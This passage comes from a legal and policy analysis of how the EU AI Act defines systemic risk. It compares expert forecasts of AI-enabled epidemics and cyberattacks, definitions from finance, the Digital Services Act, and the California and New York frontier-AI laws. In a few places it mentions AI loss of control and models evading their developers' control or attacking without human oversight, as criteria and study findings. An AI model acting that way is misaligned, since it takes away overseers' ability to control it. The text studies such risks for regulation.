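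Suppose that nobody knows the probability of the disaster, and that informed estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year. The second model's expected harm is then between €1 million and €1 billion a year, which could be a hundred times lower than the first model's or ten times higher. Waiting for experience would hardly help, because a decade without a disaster is likely whichever estimate is right. The chance of one is about 90% at the highest of these probabilities and above 99.9% at the lowest. By the end of that decade, the provider will also have replaced the model many times.

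Even if the probabilities were known exactly, people might reasonably treat the two harms differently. A household hardly notices the loss of €2, while a €100 billion disaster may ruin firms, overwhelm insurers and kill people. Governments commonly spend more to prevent one great disaster than to prevent many small losses with the same total. This supports giving severity priority. But severity alone sets no limit on which risks count, since almost any capable model could play some part in an imaginable catastrophe. A provider that had to guard equally against every such catastrophe could not set priorities.

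The real cases resemble the example fairly closely. Röttger and colleagues think harms from wide use are almost certainly occurring already, but they report no consensus on either the probability or the exact severity of harm from frontier capabilities.

### Why the probability is hard to estimate

Other industries do estimate the probability of rare disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, traces the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries and describes its first large-scale application, a 1975 study associated with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analysts broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined these into a probability for the whole. Such methods assume that engineers can identify most of the ways a system may fail before it does. This is plausible for a reactor, which has a known list of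 pumps and valves. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, because people keep finding new uses for it.

There is also little historical data for estimating the probability of harm. Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti (2025) observes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and there has been no series of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a frequency. Cyberattacks are common but poorly recorded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they cannot report attacks they never detected.

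Attackers also adapt to defences, whereas a valve does not change its behaviour after an inspection. A criminal can choose another target if the first is well defended, or another AI model if the first refuses to help. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on how defenders respond to their own estimates of it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that cyber risks are highly interdependent, because an attack on one system can cascade into others.

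Errors in probability estimates multiply along a causal chain. Suppose a disaster requires five things to happen in turn, and the estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. In the extreme case, all five errors point the same way and the final figure is wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If the estimate were 1 in 1,000, the true probability could then be anywhere from about 1 in 4 to 1 in 243,000. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical combined error is nearer a factor of 12. But they often are not independent, because an analyst who overrates what AI can do at one step will probably overrate it at the next.

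The probability of harm also depends heavily on how others use the model. *Recital 110* lists misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools among the conditions that influence systemic risk. A model that answers questions behind a filter poses a different risk from the same model connected to a company's payment system, and the provider may not know which customers have connected it to such systems.

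Before estimating a probability, a provider also has to decide which event it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous until one knows which event the forecaster had in mind. With AI, the choice of event can make the same risk look small or large. A model that causes harm in one conversation in a million seems very safe, but if 50 million people each have one conversation a day, it causes harm about 50 times a day.

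Finally, estimates go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute measures a model's cyber capability by how long the tasks it can complete would take human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A risk assessment that took half a year would describe models that were no longer the most advanced.

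### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people can know the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unlike any other that there are no similar cases to count. By these definitions, the €2 losses in the example are a risk and the disaster is an uncertainty. Article 3(2) presupposes that someone can supply a probability, but many of the dangers that Article 3(65) covers are uncertainties.

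Carey makes a related criticism, that the Act's "systemic risk" is a proxy for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do, not a quantifiable category. He compares AI to nuclear power, which the sociologist Charles Perrow thought had not been around long enough for its dangers to become clear. Carey also distinguishes uncertainty, which more data reduces, from ambiguity, where people interpret the same scientific results differently and more data may not help.

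Not everyone accepts Knight's division between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability such as 1 in 300 can express how strongly someone expects an event, even one that can happen only once. People can bet on these estimates, revise them when evidence arrives, and record how often they were right. Uncertainty is then a matter of degree, which can be seen in how far informed people disagree. Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe has to rely on this view to some extent, so it matters whether experts agree and how well they predict the answers to questions whose answers are eventually known.

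For loss of control over an AI system, even Bayesian estimates are scarce. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that most empirical studies of the relevant capabilities do not discuss probabilities. It reviews the evidence for several properties that a dangerous system would need, and characterises loss of control as "weakly plausible". It does not combine its findings into one estimate, because no validated model shows how the properties work together and having all of them might still not be sufficient for loss of control. Such a danger may well be foreseeable under Article 3(65), but no one could give it a value under Article 3(2), which defines risk partly by the probability of harm.

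### Forecasts of epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that probability.

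In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The second estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against manipulation and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

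Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level on the test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had badly underestimated AI on the one forecast that anyone could check at once.

Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite error and overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting basic laboratory tasks, some with AI models and internet access and others with the internet alone. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the outcome by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete all three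 core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew most about the subject, were furthest off, with forecasts of 40% and 30%. The superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 16% and 8%.

The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show what current models can do, but it is more useful as a test of the forecasters. These 77 people also estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, this time defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's, but individual estimates varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a 200-fold range. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered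 their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed notably.

The two surveys' results are hard to reconcile. The earlier panel's median rose to 1.5% when its members assumed that AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI had met that condition before the second survey began, yet the second panel's median was still 0.3%. This suggests that people's answers to "what if AI could do this?" are a poor guide to what they will believe once AI can. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the panels and definitions differed.

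Righetti, at the research organisation GovAI, used a model with six parameters instead of asking directly for a final probability. The model covers only an epidemic caused by one attacker or a very small group. Righetti estimates the present risk at 0.15% a year (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%). If AI passed certain thresholds of usefulness to such an attacker and nobody added safeguards, the estimate would rise to 1.0% (range: 0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the higher figure has a range of 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at somewhat lower figures, 0.1% rising to 0.6%.

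A sevenfold increase is alarming, but the upper end of the range for present risk is higher than the central estimate for future risk. Two people could therefore accept the model and still disagree about whether the risk is already greater than Righetti expects it to become. Righetti acknowledges that experts have reached opposite conclusions from similar models of nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends using expected harm to set limits on AI misuse, but finds the biological evidence too thin to support a quantitative minimum.

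### Models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks should be easier to quantify, since they happen constantly and their costs are mostly financial. In a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

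As a hypothetical example, if 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds and each success costs €200,000, the expected harm is €10 million a year. If AI increases all four factors by half, the expected harm grows roughly fivefold, to about €50 million, because the factors multiply. Modest help at several points can therefore increase harm more than a large improvement at one.

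The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, from data on past attacks and expert review. They then needed estimates of how the factors would change as AI scored higher on two tests of hacking skill. Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine gave estimates for one of the nine models. They answered, discussed their reasons and answered again, each time giving a best guess and a range. This took so much work that, for the full set of models, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different specialists. A computer then drew many random combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

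The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder very skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

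The human answers had flaws too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies a similar approach to malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It combines past cases with a small pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters. If AI made a certain advanced capability widely available, the median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 would roughly triple, and expected yearly damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The paper describes these estimates as highly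 uncertain, and the respondents disagreed about which safeguards would work best.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks as part of the solution. These networks, which Murray and colleagues already use, are diagrams of linked causes in which evidence about one link, such as a new test result, changes the probabilities of the others. They make estimates easier to update, which helps when models change every few months, but they cannot make up for missing data about attackers.

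### A survey of many kinds of harm

In the largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, from false information to weapons, they spread their probabilities over five levels of severity. The highest level, catastrophe, meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

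For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophe within five years was above 10% if governments and companies took no additional measures. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. With pragmatic and affordable measures, the average probability was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

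These figures are much higher than the epidemic forecasts, largely because the question was different. It counted either a financial loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, and the loss is far easier to imagine. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of those tournaments required about 800 million deaths. Most of the gap may therefore come from different definitions of "catastrophe", so the probability estimates depend on how severe a harm must be to count.

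The study's confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, not how far such experts, as a group, might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

### The value and the danger of rough numbers

A company that releases a model has decided, at least implicitly, that the risk is acceptable. An explicit estimate lets others criticize that decision. Righetti's calculations are available as an online tool where readers can enter their own assumptions. Without numbers, two people may both call a danger "serious" and never find out that they mean very different things. Murray and colleagues hope that published figures will let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

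Probability estimates also help in choosing between precautions. The experts who expected safeguards to reduce the epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4% may have been wrong about both figures and still right that the safeguards would remove most of the danger. Such comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates, because an error that affects both sides, such as a wrong guess about the number of attackers, largely cancels out. The reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues defend is therefore somewhat more practical than it first appears, since it requires a comparison between models rather than an exact probability for each.

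Such figures are more dangerous in law than in research. A researcher who publishes 1.0% with a range from 0.15% to 13% is open about the uncertainty, but a company's board or a regulator may remember only the 1.0%. If providers choose the method, they also have an incentive to choose one that makes their systems look safe, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". In the five-step chain, a provider that picked the lowest defensible figure at every step could reduce its estimate by a factor of 243.

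Quantifying risk can also lead assessors to neglect harms that are hard to count. Murray and colleagues express risk as yearly economic damage, which suits ransomware better than the loss of a free election. Saeri and colleagues did include damage to democracy and rights, but they suspect that some experts concentrated on financial loss because it was easier to quantify. They also doubt whether the descriptions at each level were equivalent, since lasting authoritarian rule might be far worse than a million deaths. An assessment that required a number for every harm would favour those that are easy to quantify, and half of those listed in Article 3(65) are not.

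On balance, the evidence supports using probability estimates to compare models and precautions and to find weak assumptions. But informed people disagree by a factor of 200, which is too much to justify a rule that classifies a danger as systemic above, say, 1 in 1,000 a year. Broad risk levels could be a compromise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes an adaptation of the nuclear industry's methods in which assessors trace how a model's features could lead to harm, assign a level of risk instead of an exact probability, and record their assumptions and uncertainty. The Code of Practice requires signatories to estimate both probability and severity.

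*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, starts from essentially the same idea as Article 3(2). It assigns a loss to each possible outcome and defines risk as the expected loss, which is the average loss across all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Even with better forecasts, someone must specify how to measure the loss and how much risk is acceptable before the result can be used. Those are choices about values, and neither Article 3(2) nor Article 3(65) specifies them.

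## Do other laws and fields define such risks more precisely?

Economists were debating systemic risk in banking by the 1990s, and risk researchers have since applied the idea to society in general. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the term for online platforms, while California and New York have passed laws on "catastrophic risk" from AI. Each of these approaches is more precise than the AI Act on some point, such as which system might fail, which companies have duties or how many people would have to die, but none sets a minimum probability of harm.

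### Systemic risk in finance

Hacker and colleagues write that finance has historically had a good definition of systemic risk: cascading failures that destabilise the financial system as a whole. Specialists in the field have been less confident. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define it as the chance that a whole system will break down, and not just some of its parts. The evidence of such a breakdown in banking is that many banks fail at about the same time. But they also write that the term means different things to different people, and they find three concepts in common use:

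- A large shock harms most of the economy at once.
- Banks fall like dominoes. Bank A fails to repay Bank B, which loses more than its capital and so fails to repay Bank C.
- One bank fails, and people withdraw their money from similar banks before they know whether those banks are sound.

Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, compares another set of definitions and finds them inconsistent. One starts with any "event", another with a modest economic shock, and another with a default by a single firm. They also differ on the result, which ranges from a series of losses along a chain of institutions to mere "repercussions" for others. They share only the idea that a trigger causes a chain of bad economic consequences. Schwarcz quotes the chain-of-losses definition from Kaufman, who had published it by 1995, as an example of the confusion. Hacker and colleagues mistakenly credit it to Schwarcz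 and present it as a refinement that followed the 2008 crisis.

The confusion over "systemic risk" may come from the term's origins. *What Is Systemic Risk, Anyway?* (2009), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, part of the US central bank, traces the term to policy discussions rather than economic theory. Officials could use the term without the exact meaning a theory would have given it.

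EU Regulation 1092/2010 created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system. Article 2(c), as quoted by Hacker and colleagues, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy (the production and sale of ordinary goods and services).

This definition resembles Article 3(65) of the AI Act. It refers to the internal market, contains no figures, and mentions likelihood only by requiring that the disruption have the "potential" to do serious harm. The important difference is that it specifies which system might break down. Article 3(65) lists interests that might suffer, from public health to society as a whole, but no system whose failure would make a risk systemic.

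The reference to the market also makes more sense in finance. When banks fail, most people feel the effects through the market, because firms cannot borrow and may stop paying wages. An epidemic kills people before it damages the market.

One of Schwarcz's ideas transfers easily to AI. No bank has enough incentive to limit its risk-taking for the sake of the whole system, because others would bear many of the losses from a collapse. Schwarcz compares this to a shared pasture that each farmer overgrazes. An AI company likewise has too little incentive to keep its model from helping someone start an epidemic, because nearly all the victims would be strangers to the company. This is a reason to regulate such risks, but it does not help decide which ones are large enough to regulate.

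### Counting the banks that would fail

Finance is more precise about measuring systemic risk than about defining it. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, Taylor explains that a clear definition and measure would help limit government rescues, because a government would have no reason to rescue a firm whose failure did not qualify as systemic.

One way to measure the domino effect is to calculate how many other banks a failing bank would bring down:

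1. Choose a bank, assume that it fails, and assume a loss rate, which is the share of their money that its creditors lose.
2. For every other bank, multiply the amount the failed bank owes it by the loss rate.
3. Compare the result with that bank's capital, the cushion of its own funds that absorbs losses. If the loss is larger, the bank fails too.
4. Repeat the calculation for the creditors of each newly failed bank until no more banks fail, then count the failures.

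Suppose a bank with €50 million of capital has lent €100 million to another bank that fails. At a loss rate of 60%, the lender loses €60 million and fails as well, but at 10% it loses €10 million and survives.

Kaufman and Scott describe the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposited money with it or lent to it. The federal deposit insurer protected all the creditors, so none of these banks lost anything, but congressional staff worked out what would have happened otherwise. At a loss of 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent and another 56 would have lost at least half their capital. At 10 cents on the dollar, no other bank would have failed.

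They also report a simulation by the economist Craig Furfine, based on loans between US banks in early 1998. If the largest borrower had failed and its creditors had lost 40%, between two and six other banks would have failed, together holding less than 1% of all bank assets. At a 5% loss rate, roughly that of Continental Illinois, no other banks would have failed.

The method works because the system has clear boundaries. Regulators have a list of the banks, the banks' accounts record what each is owed, and realistic loss rates can be estimated from past failures. A bank also fails at a definite point. None of this exists for the harms in Article 3(65). Nobody has a full list of the products and decisions that depend on a given AI model, and no measure equivalent to bank capital shows how much false information a democracy can withstand.

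The calculation assumes that the first bank fails, so it measures the impact of a failure and not its probability. To assess risk as Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines it, a regulator would still have to estimate how likely the bank was to fail.

It also counts only direct debts between banks. Kaufman and Scott found little evidence that one bank's failure had ever made sound US banks insolvent, and they thought that losses from a shared shock were more common than one failure causing another. Five years later, the financial crisis spread largely through mortgage losses shared by many institutions and the loss of confidence that followed. The earlier calculations left out both, though they were not wrong about direct debts.

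AI could fail in a similar way if several models with similar training data or designs made the same mistake at the same time, which Hacker and colleagues describe as a "multi-model" risk. If five companies' models all misjudged the same kind of loan, banks that had chosen different suppliers would still lose money together. Article 55 requires each provider to assess its own model, so each could conclude that its share of the problem was small.

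### Risk research

Outside finance, the term has a much wider meaning. Carey explains that the OECD's 2003 report *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century* defined systemic risks as those that affect systems society depends on, such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The report traced these risks to demographic, environmental, technological and socioeconomic change. On technology, it emphasised that closer connections can both spread harm and help people respond to it. Carey gives the example of air travel, which lets helpers reach a disaster quickly but also helped to spread Covid-19.

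Carey also draws on the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who describes systemic risks by four features. A coding model that sometimes writes programs with a subtle security flaw could have all of them:

- **Complexity:** many causes interact. The flaw does harm only if a programmer overlooks it and an attacker later finds it.
- **Uncertainty:** nobody can predict precisely when harm will occur or how bad it will be.
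- **Ambiguity:** two experts might agree on how many flaws the model produces but disagree about whether that is acceptable, given that human programmers make mistakes too.
- **Ripple effects:** harm spreads beyond the system where it began. If the flaw shuts down a hospital's computers, other hospitals have to take its patients, and insurers may raise their prices for everyone.

This account fits the dangers of AI better than a calculation based on bank debts. It also helps explain why probabilities are hard to estimate. A regulator could use the four features to choose how to study a risk. For example, it could consult the public where people disagree about values and commission tests where they disagree about facts.

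As a legal test, however, Renn's list would be even more open-ended than Article 3(65). It has no thresholds, and most large technologies have all four features to some degree. Two of the features, uncertainty and ambiguity, depend on what people know and think about a danger, not on how much harm it does. A danger could therefore become less systemic in Renn's sense once researchers understood it better, even if it still killed as many people. A company that did little research would face more uncertainty than one that did a lot, which is a poor basis for assigning heavier duties.

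Carey argues that AI differs from finance because financial crises arise inside the system, while the risks of general-purpose models also arise from their interaction with society. This somewhat overstates the difference, because Kaufman and Scott include shocks from outside the banking system in their account of systemic risk. The contrast is more convincing when applied to where the harm ends up. Analysts can trace a financial loss from one set of accounts to the next, but no comparable records exist for harm that passes from a model to a newspaper and then to an election.

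Hacker and colleagues compare definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and find four recurring themes: the scale of the harm, collective damage that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures cascade. Several of these definitions begin with "the risk" or "the probability" of something, but the level of probability is not one of the four themes. The AI Act, which describes the kind of harm at length but barely addresses its likelihood, is therefore fairly typical.

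### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define systemic risk. Instead, it specifies which companies have to look for such risks and which subjects they have to cover. Under Article 33, the extra duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 then lists four categories of risk for them to assess:

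- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Article 34 also requires companies to consider the severity and probability of these risks. It sets no level for either, but it makes clear that probability matters, which the AI Act's two definitions leave unclear.

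The main advantage of this approach is that the scope of the law does not depend on the meaning of "systemic risk". A platform can find out whether it is covered by counting its users. Under the AI Act, doubt about the term can affect both who has the extra duties and what those duties require.

Hacker and colleagues point out two further differences between the DSA and the AI Act. The DSA has no equivalent of "high-impact capabilities", so a platform's risks do not stop being systemic because a rival has become more advanced. It also has no market test, so a platform does not have to assess whether false information about an election would affect the Union market.

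The list doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as systemic. One false post about a polling station concerns an election, but nobody would call it a systemic risk. Recital 80 refers to "rapid and wide" spread, which helps only a little, because a platform still has to decide how rapid and how wide. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whose criticism Hacker and colleagues discuss, describe a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can reach different but legitimate assessments of the same risk, and neither platforms nor regulators have a principled way to choose between them. Other critics worry that such an open list makes the outcome depend on political pressure and negotiation.

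The threshold also means that a forum for planning violence with two million users has no duties under Article 34, while a large and fairly harmless shopping site may have them. Counting users works better for platforms, whose harm comes largely from the size of their audience, than for a model that could help a single user build a weapon.

The two laws also concern different kinds of spread. Hacker and colleagues describe spread under the DSA as "horizontal", from user to user, and spread under the AI Act as "vertical", from a model into the products that firms build on it. A false story can spread both ways if a model writes it and a social network recommends it to millions of people.

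Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid duplicate work when a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model. Authorities should presume that the company's DSA assessment fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Applying this exception requires comparing the DSA, which does not define "systemic risk", with the AI Act, whose definition is unclear. The presumption seems reasonable for false information about elections, which the DSA lists as a risk. It would be hard to defend for help with biological weapons, which an assessment of a social network's content and recommendations would not normally examine.

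### Numbers in California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closest to providing the figures the AI Act lacks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. It has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

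The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both a large enough harm and one of the three types of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as if they were alternatives. A model that contributed to a thousand deaths by giving bad medical advice would therefore not meet the definition.

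New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording, including the same thresholds, types of conduct and exclusions, but adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. A stock-market crash alone therefore could not meet the Act's $1 billion threshold, even though an economist might consider it a textbook case of financial systemic risk.

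New York lawmakers changed both the casualty threshold and the wording on likelihood when they revised their AI bill. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version about "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which was a test of likelihood without a figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and agreed with the legislature to align it with California's law. The final text halves the casualty threshold, and its definition no longer contains the word "probable".

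Neither state defines "foreseeable" or "material". "Foreseeable" raises the same problem as "reasonably foreseeable" in the AI Act. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, and it largely has to take the place of a minimum probability, which the laws do not set. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people. Most people would probably not call that risk material. If the attack killed ten million people instead, the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.00006 to ten a year. Both attacks exceed the threshold of 50 victims, but the laws do not specify whether a smaller probability can be material when the harm is much greater.

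Fixed numbers also produce arbitrary results near the threshold. Two separate attacks that each kill or seriously injure 40 people do not count, because the harm must come from a single incident. The definition also excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as discrimination in millions of hiring decisions. These omissions allow a company to apply the definition without having to compare deaths with a loss of trust.

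One of the exclusions creates a difference from EU law. A risk is not catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. If instructions for making a dangerous virus are available from an older AI model but not from any book or website, the exclusion does not apply, and a new model that provides them may still pose a catastrophic risk. Hacker and colleagues favour a reading of Article 3(65) under which the same risk would not be systemic in the EU, because the new model has not made it significantly worse.

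These laws also rely less on their definition of risk than the AI Act does. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties apply only if the developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million. A company can check both figures without deciding whether its model is dangerous. It must then publish and follow a safety framework, but it sets the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities itself. Neither law requires the company to keep the risk below a particular level. New York's penalties are modest by EU standards, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

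Because parts of California's law may become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers. The reviews are annual, starting by 1 January 2027. They do not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless the legislature changes them.

Congress or the courts could still override both laws, and New York's amended act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that eight days before Hochul signed the original act, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described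 a House proposal to suspend such laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later Senate draft would also override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. The state definitions stand until Congress passes such a bill or a court intervenes.

### Three cases compared

Three invented cases show how much the choice of definition matters. In the first, hackers use an advanced AI model to write code for an attack that cuts off electricity in several EU countries for three days. In the second, someone follows a model's instructions to make and release a virus that kills 200,000 people. In the third, a political group uses a model to write false stories about a candidate, and social networks spread them to 30 million voters in the week before an election.

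The table compares the laws as if the companies involved were large enough, and the models advanced enough, to fall under each one, and as if the American laws applied in Europe.

| Approach | Attack on the power grid | Epidemic | False information before an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Article 2(c) of Regulation 1092/2010 | Only if it disrupts the financial system, for example by stopping payments | Only if it disrupts the financial system, for example through panic in the markets | Almost certainly not |
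| Risk research, OECD and Renn | Yes, because the failure spreads to hospitals, transport and telecommunications | Yes | Probably, because the effects are uncertain, disputed and wide, though elections are not among the OECD's examples |
| Digital Services Act | Generally not, unless a platform helps to spread illegal material used in the attack | Not the making of the virus, but platforms must consider false health information about it | Yes, if the spread is serious enough |
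| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, if humans direct the attack | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help that is not publicly available elsewhere | No |
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Yes, if advanced models make such attacks significantly more likely or more severe | Yes, on the same condition | Disputed |

The epidemic causes the least disagreement. It would be severe on any scale, and the definitions written for AI or for society in general all cover it. The financial and platform laws cover only some of its consequences because they were written for other problems. A more exact definition would add little for this kind of danger, and the difficulty is in estimating its probability.

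A three-day power grid blackout could easily kill more than 50 people, yet the state laws would not treat it as a catastrophic risk if human hackers were in charge throughout. It could qualify if the model had planned and carried out the same attack without meaningful supervision. The condition about who controls the attack therefore matters more here than the exact figures for deaths and damage. Article 3(65) has no such condition, and its vaguer wording covers the blackout whether humans or the model controlled the attack.

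In the election case, the DSA and the state laws give clear answers because their drafters decided in advance whether to include elections, not because they had a better way of measuring damage to democracy. The DSA places its duties on the social networks that spread the stories. The company whose model generated them has no duties under that law unless it also runs a very large platform or search engine. Of the five approaches, only the AI Act could require that company to assess and reduce the risk, and whether it does depends partly on the disputed meaning of "Union market".

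## How is a model classified when the risk itself is not measured?

The company whose model wrote the false election stories would have to assess that risk only if the model were classified as having "systemic risk". A model can be classified this way even if no one has identified a risk. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies models by their capabilities, which it presumes from the amount of computation used in training. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

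### Two routes into the class

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in the first route. This wording is odd because the first route doesn't mention impact separately from capabilities. The drafters presumably meant the impact that the most advanced models usually have, which the article does not describe.

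Annex XIII lists seven criteria for these designations:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or its cost, duration or energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on capability tests, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
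- its reach among businesses in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

Five of these criteria describe the model and two describe its users. None requires an estimate of the probability or severity of harm, so an official could apply the whole Annex without assessing risk as Article 3(2) defines it.

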